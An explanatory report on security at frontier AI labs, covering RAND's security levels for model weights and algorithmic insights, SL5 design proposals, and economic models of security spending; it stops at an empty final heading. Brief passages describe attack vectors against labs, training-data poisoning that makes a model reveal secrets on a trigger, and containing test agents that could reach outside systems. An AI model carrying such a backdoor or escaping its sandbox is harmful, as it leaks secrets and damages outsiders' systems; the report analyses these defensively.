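# Security at frontier AI labs and the pressure to choose the cheapest safeguards

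## What frontier labs protect, and the claim about competition

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available. Like any technology company, a lab has to keep intruders out of its networks. It also holds a few assets that criminals and foreign governments badly want, and it runs AI agents (models that can execute commands, browse the web and edit files) that could themselves break into other people's computers.

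A safeguard is any measure that makes theft, misuse, or a model's unauthorised actions less likely or less harmful. Strong safeguards cost money and often slow research. Labs also compete to release the best model first, and many people who study the field expect this competition to push labs toward the cheapest safeguards.

### Three things at stake

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, focused on them in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the product of all the expensive inputs, namely data, computing power and research. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid that expense but still need the model's architecture (its structure before training) and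 enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent for about 750 words of text. They can also remove the restrictions that the developer trained into the model, and the developer cannot monitor the copy.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has trouble moving terabytes of data out unnoticed. Most employees need to use the model but don't need to read the weights file, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that only answers queries.

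**Algorithmic insights** are the techniques and know-how that make training work, held in code, documents and people's heads. They include model architectures, recipes for cleaning data, methods for refining a model after its main training, and ways to run it cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these assets. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

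**Outside systems** are the third concern. Containment means the technical barriers that keep a model in testing or training away from systems it should not reach. The usual method is sandboxing, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as limiting the ways an agent can directly influence the world, for instance by blocking it from posting to the internet. This is difficult because some tests require a model to attempt dangerous things, and some uses require it to act on real systems, which complete isolation would prevent.

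Each kind of failure harms different people. A leaked insight mainly hurts the lab that paid for it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether the wider spread of such knowledge harms society at all. Stolen weights hurt the lab and anyone the thief then attacks. When containment fails, the victim may be a stranger whose computer the agent reached. Economists would call that loss an external harm because it falls on someone other than the company whose failure caused it.

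### RAND's five security levels

People who might steal from a lab range from hobbyists to intelligence services, and a defence that stops a hobbyist may do nothing against an intelligence service. RAND therefore defined five classes of attacker by staff, time and budget, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the matching class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
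|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
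| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

RAND put insiders at the same level as crime syndicates because it judged that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. It deliberately used weaker wording for SL5. A lab at any lower level "can likely" stop most of the operations that level is meant to counter, whereas a lab at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

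To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting outdated software to bribery, planted job candidates and military takeover, and RAND found evidence that most had been used in real attacks. The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters, then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a lab that plans only against criminals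 could overlook them.

RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of the experts' opinions, which converged on SL1 and SL2 but differed on the higher levels. Some experts believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. As of mid-2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected it to require new research and help from national security agencies.

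### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

For the 2026 extension, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. They kept the nine categories and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. These six include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and learning from former employees. Such methods couldn't get terabytes of weights out of a building, but they work on insights because a valuable idea can be very small. Workshop participants said that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

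Size is only one reason insights are hard to protect. Many engineers need an insight to do their jobs, so a lab cannot confine it to a handful of people. The same insight may be in source code, a slide deck, a chat thread and several people's memories. Outsiders can sometimes infer it from how the finished model behaves. The experts also rated several ways to attack a lab as feasible even for amateurs, including through exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and careless former staff.

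The lab's own models also increase the risk of leaks. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show an employee material they aren't cleared to see, and an attacker might poison training data so that a deployed model reveals secrets in response to a trigger.

The experts agreed on compartmentalisation as the defence, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), staff informally share research only with the teams that need it. At ISL5, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments or works on insights remotely, and staff might live on site. Research often advances when somebody combines ideas from several areas, so these rules hinder the work they are meant to protect.

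Both RAND scales concern theft and leakage. Neither measures containment, so a lab could score well on both even if its test agents could reach the internet.

### The claim about competition

Versions of the claim appear throughout the literature on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a lab that cuts safety testing to release sooner, which pressures its rivals to do the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom and cites the concern in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market forces to make firms release models even when they privately understood that serious harm was probable. These are arguments from incentives and a forecast. They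 mostly concern testing and release dates, and may not apply to locks, access controls and sandboxes.

The claim is that competition leads labs to choose the safeguards that take the least money and time, even when more demanding ones would prevent more harm. A weak safeguard counts as an instance only if a stronger measure was available, the lab knew about it, the lab passed it over because of the money or time it required, and the lab would have adopted it if no rival had been close behind.

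People often skip the last condition. A company with no competitors also prefers a cheap safeguard to an expensive one, and it has equally little reason to pay for preventing external harm. Bengio and colleagues treat this weak incentive as a market failure in its own right and competition as something that worsens it. Competition mainly increases what a lab loses when a safeguard slows research or a release, rather than what it spends on the safeguard. A monopolist that releases a product a month late still earns the revenue a month later, but a lab with rivals may lose the customers permanently. If this reasoning is right, competition should discourage safeguards that take time much more than those that only take money.

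Competition can also favour security. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of a race, and concludes that the effects of competitive pressure "need to be established within the setting being assessed". Competition may give labs a clear reason to protect algorithmic insights, because the most likely buyer of a stolen training method is a competitor.

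### Three other explanations

Labs' protection could also be weak because they don't know what works. RAND's experts disagreed about which measures matter most, and at SL4 and SL5 the measures that would greatly reduce productivity were among those they disagreed about most. Managers facing that disagreement could choose the cheaper option in good faith. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes the same distinction between actors who underestimate a risk and actors who see it correctly but find that competition has made it worth taking.

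In other cases the strong measure may not exist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects the weights even while a processor is using them, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Labs can't be blamed for not installing a product that isn't available, but it is unclear whether they could have paid for its development earlier.

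RAND also lists misconfigurations and forgotten copies of sensitive data as attack vectors, because even organisations with good policies and ample budgets make such mistakes all the time.

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Managers turn down a known, available measure to save time; safeguards loosen as a rival pulls ahead or a release nears; labs still buy expensive measures that do not slow research | Labs without close rivals are just as weak; labs accept long delays for security while rivals carry on |
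| Ignorance | Choices scatter, and some labs pay for measures that achieve little; protection improves after an audit, an attack or a new standard, whatever rivals are doing | Internal documents show that the lab had ranked the options correctly before it chose |
| No strong measure exists | All labs stop at about the same ceiling, regardless of budget or place in the race; adoption follows soon after a tool appears | Another lab or another industry already uses the measure |
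| Error | The failure breaks the lab's own rules; the repair is quick and cheap; timing bears no relation to releases | The gap stays open after somebody has reported it |

Real cases will not always fit one row. Competition can cause ignorance, when a lab has no time to test its defences, and it can cause errors by exhausting the people who configure them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* says more generally that competitive pressure often operates through other mechanisms, such as thinner safety margins and earlier deployment. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a slower route, in which each generation of models that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards, until people under commercial pressure sincerely regard a thin margin as normal. An investigator at such a lab would see honest misjudgement in every document, but could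 still trace it to competition.

### Why the evidence is thin

Most of the evidence that would distinguish these explanations is inside the labs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to security are legitimately confidential, since publishing a description of a lab's defences would help attackers. They also observe that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that when a lab grants deeper access, it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that reviewers who learn about a lab's security architecture become a risk to its security, and that those who work for several labs may carry know-how from one to another.

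Poor security can look like good security from outside for a long time, so a lack of known thefts proves little either way. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

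Even with full access, researchers couldn't observe how the same lab would behave without rivals. They have to rely on mathematical models, experiments with volunteers, data from other industries, comparisons between labs, or one lab's conduct before and after a competitor catches up. Each of these substitutes changes something besides competition. For example, a richer lab may face more determined attackers than a poorer one. By the time a competitor catches up, a lab's own models have usually become more capable too, which is a reason to tighten security regardless of competition.

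## What stronger security costs a lab

A safeguard requires money and researchers' time, and it takes months or years to get working. All three requirements rise steeply with the security level. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary office security, while SL5 would need chips and buildings that do not exist yet.

### The cheaper measures

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier labs, lists the security measures the Forum regards as foundational. They include phishing-resistant multi-factor login, encryption of stored weights, "least privilege" (people and programs get only the access their work requires), and a rule that critical operations need two administrators. The Forum gives no prices, but it took most of the list from existing cybersecurity practice, so a lab can buy existing products and hire people who have installed them before.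 Researchers lose a few seconds at login and sometimes wait for a colleague's approval.

Limits on who can read the weights are a greater burden, and they affect some staff more than others. An engineer who only sends queries to a model will hardly notice them. Someone who studies the model's internal workings, or tunes it to run faster, may need the weights themselves. At SL3 a lab also has to build restricted interfaces for such people, and every unusual experiment may require a change to the interface.

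Some labs have begun adopting measures from the next level up, SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting labs' internal models, reports that Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, as SL4 requires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it uses network controls rather than the hardware limit that SL4 requires. Approved-program lists are fairly inexpensive to buy, but they slow daily work because a researcher who wants a new tool must wait for somebody to check it.

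### What SL5 would require

The most detailed public design for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Task Force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), contains 43 controls in 10 families.

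A control is a single requirement, such as two-person approval for certain commands. The draft adapts controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organisations already use, and adds instructions specific to AI. Twenty of the 43 controls cover either communications protection or supply-chain risk. The full list will be much longer, because SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

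Thiergart and colleagues started with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take the longest to put in place. Adding radio shielding to a finished building or new circuits to a finished chip is harder than changing a password rule, which a lab can do in an afternoon.

| Part of the design | What the lab needs | What researchers give up | Why it has to start early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; separate enclaves for machines that read the weights | Internet access; interactive coding inside the enclaves | The layout affects where a lab can build and how it can train |
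| Buildings | Windowless, radio-shielded rooms based on US rules for classified material | Wireless devices, cameras, video calls | Builders should install the shielding during construction |
| Chips | AI processors that hide data from their host computer and resist tampering | Freedom to run unapproved code on them | Manufacturers need years, and must include the features before production |
| Staff | Five sensitivity tiers, background disclosures, repeat screening every 13 to 18 months | Privacy and, at higher tiers, some freedom to take outside jobs | The lab must build a vetting operation and may need government help |
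| Supplies and data | Inspected hardware; a holding area for all outside data | Immediate use of new data and code | Suppliers must accept the rules, and screening methods need research |

The personnel rules could be among the most disruptive. Every access point to the SL5 network is inside a secured area, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Only staff in the highest tier may enter without an escort, so a researcher one tier down would need a top-tier colleague with them the whole time they worked there.

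The network protects the weights partly through a hardware cap on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get a large file out in a useful time. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the cap. At 10 kilobytes a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take just over three years, while roughly 1,700 words of text could still leave every second. That might be enough for a lab's own researchers, but a public chatbot with millions of users would need far more.

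The draft prohibits outside connections, so a lab could not sell online access to a model it kept on this network. In 2024, RAND assumed that commercial models need to be constantly available online, which it saw as a constraint on isolating them. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The draft's main use case partly avoids this problem because it concerns a lab close to automating its own AI research, which might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

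Training may also become harder, because each enclave must fit within a single facility and transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. A lab that trains one model across several distant sites might have to stop doing so, or send couriers between the sites every day with updates to the model. Thiergart and colleagues describe the courier option as speculative and ask for better ideas.

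The draft tries to limit the damage to research. Offices in cities such as San Francisco could join the network through encrypted links. Outside the enclaves, AI models could write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. People who understand a lab's daily work helped shape these compromises. The contributors include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, although contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

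### Parts that money cannot yet buy

Some of the design depends on unfinished research. RAND recommended developing devices for machine learning similar to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant units that use cryptographic keys without revealing them. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial AI chips still fell short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation relies on a secure area in the host computer's processor, so the AI chip does not control its own protection. The manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises.

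Screening training data is harder still. An attacker can hide material in it that makes the finished model misbehave, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They require labs to isolate outside data and invest in better detection, even though the research may not succeed.

Legal and political limits affect how labs can vet their staff. Private companies can't search government records the way security-clearance investigators can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely they monitor employees. Thiergart judged US clearances too slow for the AI industry and noted that labs rely heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens. A lab with a strict nationality rule would therefore lose some of its researchers, as well as having to pay for the checks.

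Just Security, an online journal of national security law, relayed a report that US officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but that industry objections had kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. A presidential memorandum the same month listed help with personnel vetting as a form of support for labs, which could shift some of the cost to the government.

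### The cash cost

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of any of their controls. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, gave a rare dollar figure in his proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimating that full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions in funding". A frontier data centre is expensive even with ordinary security, and he gave no breakdown separating the cost of the computing equipment from the extra cost of securing it.

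Nevo proposes the data centres as one part of a national programme lasting two to three years, in which the White House would coordinate defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. The programme would start with a feasibility study. Small pilot facilities would then run finished models without training new ones, so that engineers could test the security technology and train staff. The government would build at full scale only after the pilots. It would own the facilities and operate them through partnerships with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

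The remaining work covers software, hardware, personnel and continuing security operations, and much of it would be beyond any single lab, whatever its budget. A lab's codebase can run to billions of lines, so Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to share its techniques for auditing software and the defence research agency DARPA to develop ways of rewriting insecure code. Government laboratories would share anti-tamper technology with chip designers, and the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter.

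These sums are hard to compare with what labs spend on security now, because Nevo, Thiergart and colleagues and *Closing the AI Security Gap* give no security budget or headcount for any lab. The essay does give valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $380 billion for Anthropic in February. A $30 billion programme would equal about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI's valuation. However, a valuation is not cash a company can spend, and the essay notes that the capital raised has gone mainly into computing power. A security team has to compete for funds with chips, which a manager can connect directly to a better model.

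### Why delay can cost more than equipment

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model will earn a lab $1 billion a month for a year. If no rival is near, a safeguard that delays the release by a month only postpones this income, which costs about $90 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. If a rival will release something better on a fixed date twelve months away, the delayed lab can sell its model for only eleven months and loses about $1 billion. The rival makes the delay about eleven times as expensive, although the price of the safeguard itself is unchanged.

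Safeguards that slow everyday research add up in a similar way. A lab that worked 10 per cent more slowly would finish the year about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, and would fall further behind each year. Thiergart expected the strict compartments common in US government programmes to impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. She also thought it extremely hard to get engineers to move to remote data centres. She works closely with lab security teams, but these are her judgements, and she put no percentage on the slowdown. Even a small slowdown could outweigh the purchase price of the safeguards at a lab with close rivals.

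Safety research would also slow down. Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms need direct access to its weights, so under the SL5 draft they would work inside the enclaves, where all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. A manager may resist such a rule because of a competitor's release date or because it would slow the lab's own safety team.

### Why late security costs more

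Chip manufacturers must settle security features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab that asks for them too late has to wait for another generation of chips. Buildings and vetting programmes have similar lead times. Nevo argued that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do it.

A lab that has a dangerous model before its defences are ready must either stop work on the model while builders and suppliers catch up, which could take years, or continue with protection it knows is inadequate. Spending early avoids that choice, but the lab risks paying for defences that turn out to be unnecessary or badly designed.

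This is why both Nevo and the Task Force want labs to have the option of SL5 before they need to use it. Nevo argued that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because a lab can leave the most restrictive ones switched off. Preparation then takes mainly money and some engineers' attention, and the burden on researchers comes later. If labs mostly fear delay, they should be more willing to prepare for SL5 than to operate under it. If a lab did neither, there would have to be some other reason, such as doubt about the threat or the hope that a government would pay.

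### Could one lab adopt SL5 alone?

Many people who want SL5 doubt that a lab will adopt it unless its rivals do too. The lab would have to pay for secure buildings, slow its researchers and perhaps stop selling its best model online, while its competitors carried on as before. Customers and investors could then move to a company with a better product. The public might gain little, because a foreign intelligence service that failed to steal the secure lab's model could try to steal a similar one from a less secure lab.

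A mutual promise on security would be hard to enforce. Labs keep their defences confidential, so none can easily prove that it has reached a given level of protection, and each has reason to suspect that the others are doing less than they promised. On this view, labs need a common rule, or at least a way to check one another.

Nevo warns that a lab which invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, but he does not measure that disadvantage. Other versions of the argument rest on impressions from conversations with security staff, who may know a great deal about the burden but have not run a lab under SL5. Stronger security may also have offsetting benefits. For instance, a government might prefer the most secure lab for sensitive contracts, and that revenue could make up for some lost speed.

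A binding security rule could be expensive for the industry and still remove much of the disadvantage to any one company. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to govern lab security, using interviews and case studies of seven US compliance regimes. They rated government-enforced standards highest for security but worst for the burden on industry, and self-regulation the reverse. These ratings are broad and don't measure actual costs. Because enforced standards would cover every developer of high-risk models, a compliant American lab would not be at a disadvantage to an American rival that spent less on security. It could still be at a disadvantage to a foreign rival, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could harm US competitiveness and keep small firms out.

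Labs can also reduce the burden by protecting fewer things. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models that are riskier than the company's best public model, such as versions without safety restrictions. Fewer employees would work under the strict rules, and the lab could find out how much the rules slow people down before extending them. The essay warns that proposals that ignore such burdens will lead to "further inertia".

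### Cheap measures left undone

The demands of stronger security don't explain why labs sometimes fail at the basics. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic revealed information about an unreleased model through a misconfigured content system and published some of its own source code by mistake. Careful configuration and a check before publication can prevent errors like these. They take some time, but far less than SL5 would, and they don't require a shielded building or a new chip. Competition could still have contributed if staff were rushing, but ordinary error explains the incidents at least as well.

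RAND observed that there has always been a commercial motive to secure AI models. Nevo doubts that the market will provide enough security, but agrees that companies have strong incentives to guard their intellectual property. Multi-factor login costs so little compared with training a model that even a company with no concern for the public should want it.

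## How much security a single company would choose to buy

A company with no competitors would still turn down some security measures. The first measures it buys, such as multi-factor login, stop many attacks for little money, while later ones cost more and stop fewer. Eventually, another dollar spent on security saves the company less than a dollar in expected losses, and a company that cares only about profit stops there. That may be much less security than the public needs.

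### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a model that researchers still build on. A company wants to protect one set of information, which could be a customer list or, in a lab's case, the weights of a model. With its present defences, an attack succeeds with probability v and costs the company L. (Strictly, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks. The examples below assume that somebody certainly will, so L is simply the loss.) The company can spend a sum z on extra security, which lowers the chance of a breach to

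v / (αz + 1)

Here α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The first 1/α dollars halve the chance of a breach, and the company must spend another 2/α dollars to halve it again. Its total cost is the money it spends plus the loss it still expects:

z + vL / (αz + 1)

One more dollar of security adds a dollar to the first term and takes αvL / (αz + 1)² dollars off the second. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which happens when αz + 1 equals the square root of vαL. The best spending is therefore

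z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If vαL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the company buys nothing. Above that cutoff, spending grows much more slowly than the loss because of the square root. Under this formula, the company should never spend more than 25 per cent of the loss it would expect without extra security. Gordon and Loeb found a ceiling of about 37 per cent across the two families of formulas they studied.

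The second family describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very likely to leak. In one example with a $400,000 loss, the best choice was to spend nothing if the starting chance of a breach was below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. Gordon and Loeb illustrate the upper range with the news that a firm wants to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts could leak the news that monitoring them all may cost more than the secrecy is worth. Some algorithmic insights are similarly hard to keep secret, and a lab that guards them lightly may have judged correctly that protecting them would cost too much.

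### A worked example

Suppose a lab would lose $10 billion if somebody stole its weights, and the starting chance of theft is 20 per cent. Its expected loss is then $2 billion. If α is 1 per $10 million, the first $10 million of spending halves the chance of theft. Then vαL is 200, its square root is about 14.1, and the lab should spend about $131 million. That is less than 7 per cent of the expected loss, and it leaves a 1.4 per cent chance of theft. Another $10 million would reduce the expected loss by only about $9 million.

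The table shows how the answer changes with what the lab takes into account. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the lab takes into account | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Its own $10 billion loss | $131 million | 1.4% |
| The full harm of $100 billion, including harm to outsiders | $437 million | 0.4% |
| Its own loss, when each dollar of security also costs $3 in delay | $61 million | 2.8% |
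| The full harm, with the same cost of delay | $214 million | 0.9% |
| Its own loss, when each dollar would otherwise earn $2 elsewhere | $90 million | 2.0% |
| A loss of at most $2 billion, because it would then be bankrupt | $53 million | 3.2% |

These calculations use the model outside its intended scope. Gordon and Loeb limited it to moderate losses and excluded national assets and catastrophes, because a company facing ruin would pay extra to avoid the risk. They also admit that there is no simple way to determine the probabilities, and a real lab would struggle to determine its own α as well.

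The model also holds the threat constant, whereas real attackers may give up on a target that becomes too hard. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the attacker respond. Their defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after a compromise, and the attacker then chooses how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender may fund both activities, one of them or neither. Faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely, which helps a lab whose chatbot has a flaw but not one whose weights a thief has already copied.

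### Harm that falls on other people

If the thief uses the stolen model to attack other people, the lab's own $10 billion loss may be a small part of the damage. In the example, counting the full $100 billion of damage raises the right amount to spend on security from $131 million to $437 million. The extra $306 million would prevent about $970 million of expected harm. Only about $97 million of that harm would have fallen on the lab, so a lab that counts only its own losses will not spend the extra money.

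The White House's Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by companies in general.

The size of the gap should depend on what the lab is protecting. A lab has a strong reason to guard its training methods, and it might even spend more on guarding them than is good for society, since some of the sales it loses after a leak would go to other companies rather than disappear. The gap should be largest for containment, where strangers may bear most of the damage from a failure. If external harm were the only problem, one would expect security to be strongest for training methods and weakest for containment, relative to what is at stake.

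Liability could narrow the gap. If a court could make the lab pay for all the harm, L would rise to $100 billion and the lab would want to spend the full $437 million. But a company can't pay out more than it has. A lab worth $2 billion loses $2 billion whether the harm is $20 billion or $100 billion, so it would spend about $53 million in either case. Undetected thefts weaken liability further, because victims can't sue over a theft nobody has noticed.

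### Why the quick measures come first

Gordon and Loeb count only the money a company spends on security. They leave out the time value of money and any advantage from moving first. A lab also loses money when security delays its work. If every dollar spent on security causes another three dollars in delay, z dollars of protection effectively cost the lab 4z. The optimal amount to spend on security then falls to about $61 million, and the remaining chance of theft doubles.

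Security measures differ in how much they delay work, and this affects which ones a lab buys. Suppose two measures each cost $10 million and each reduce the expected loss by $30 million. One monitors the network in the background. The other delays $30 million worth of work by making researchers wait for approvals. The first saves the lab $20 million overall, but the second isn't worth buying because its total cost is $40 million. A lab that wants to maximise profit will first buy the measures that cause little delay, including some with high prices.

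A monopolist would also combine expensive monitoring with loose access rules, since delays from stricter rules would hurt it too. So finding this pattern at a lab isn't enough to show that competition caused it.

### What a lab can afford

Some security costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose that a secure facility and a vetting team cost $100 million and reduce the chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent. A lab with $10 billion at stake would avoid $1.5 billion of expected loss, so it should buy them. A lab with $500 million at stake would avoid only $75 million, which is less than they cost, so it should not. The small lab has less of its own to lose, even though its model could be nearly as dangerous in a thief's hands.

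Gordon and Loeb's main results assume that the company already has some security and that new measures add no fixed costs. They note that a large enough fixed cost would lead the company to invest nothing. Fixed costs matter at the higher security levels, where a measure such as a shielded building gives little protection until it is complete. The 25 per cent ceiling is also a poor guide there, since a company could sensibly spend most of its expected loss on a single project that removed nearly all of the risk.

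A company that can borrow easily should fund any security measure that pays for itself, but one that is short of cash has to take the money from something else. If each dollar would otherwise buy chips that bring in two dollars, a dollar of security effectively costs two dollars, and the optimal security spending in the example falls from $131 million to $90 million.

Companies close to failure have another reason to spend less on security. The damage from a theft may take years to appear, and a lab that may not survive that long will discount it. If the lab in the example had an even chance of surviving until the loss arrived, it would count half of the $10 billion and again spend about $90 million. Competition can put a lab in this position, as can a bad product or a fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI.

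### Security that buyers cannot see

Customers could in principle pay a lab to be more secure. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), a review article, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore explained why customers often don't, using an older argument about used cars. Sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that allows for the risk of a bad car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw from the market. Anderson and Moore argued that software has a similar problem, because vendors can claim their products are secure and buyers have little reason to believe them.

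Suppose customers would pay $110 a month for a secure AI service and $100 for an insecure one, and security costs the lab $5 a month per customer. The lab and its customers could both gain from the secure version. But if customers can't tell the two apart, the lab can leave out the security, charge the same price and keep the $5. Customers who expect this will offer only $100, and then the lab can't recover the cost of security, even if it has no competitors.

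Trustworthy inspections would help if they covered the right things. A business customer cares whether a lab protects the documents it uploads. It has much less reason to care whether a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, because the lab's product would still work just as well. Even fully informed customers might therefore pay for data protection and let the lab decide how well to protect the weights.

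A lab has a reason to spend on security because customers may leave after a public breach. That incentive is weakest for defenses against the most skilled attackers, whose thefts customers are least likely to hear about.

### When better AI needs more defence

Gordon and Loeb treat the company's starting vulnerability as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, instead studies a company whose own use of AI creates the risk. The company chooses how widely to deploy an AI system and how much to spend defending it. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, and a more capable system does more damage if an attacker takes control of it, because the company has given it more data and more authority to act.

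Choi writes θ for the system's capability and λ for how severe a breach would be in that firm. With x units of deployment and d units of defence, the chance of a successful attack is x / (x + d) and the damage is λθx. The firm then minimises its expected loss plus its spending on defence, as in the Gordon–Loeb model. For each unit of deployment, the best amount of defence is

√(λθ) − 1

When λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing to defend the AI system. At λθ = 4 it buys one unit of defence for each unit of deployment, and at λθ = 9 it buys two. A firm that upgrades to a better model therefore needs more defence even if it does not deploy the model more widely.

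Because of this extra burden, the best level of deployment for a firm with λ greater than 1 falls at first as capability (θ) rises, and recovers only once θ exceeds λ. Choi illustrates this with rough values of λ based on the average cost of a data breach in different industries. For healthcare, where breaches are expensive, the best deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as θ rises from 0.5 to 2, then climbs to 1.68 at θ = 5. These are index numbers, not estimates of how much AI hospitals use.

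A planner who counted everyone's losses would add outsiders' losses to the firm's own in the formula. If outsiders lose three times as much as the firm does, the planner would multiply λ by four. At λθ = 1, the firm would buy no defence, while the planner would want one unit for each unit of deployment.

The model assumes that firms give more capable systems more access. If a firm limits each system to the data and permissions its task requires, greater capability no longer adds to the damage and the paradox can disappear. Choi argues that such controls often lag because they are slow and costly to rebuild, and that a firm may sensibly delay some of the work. A lab could fall behind on security in the same way if its models improve faster than it can reorganise, whether or not it has a close rival.

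Choi models companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, rather than labs guarding their weights. The formula fits a lab's internal agents better than it fits weight security, since those agents may have access to the lab's code and computers. The model leaves out competition, although Choi suggests that rivalry could lead firms to adopt powerful systems they would be better off refusing.

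### When competition raises safety spending

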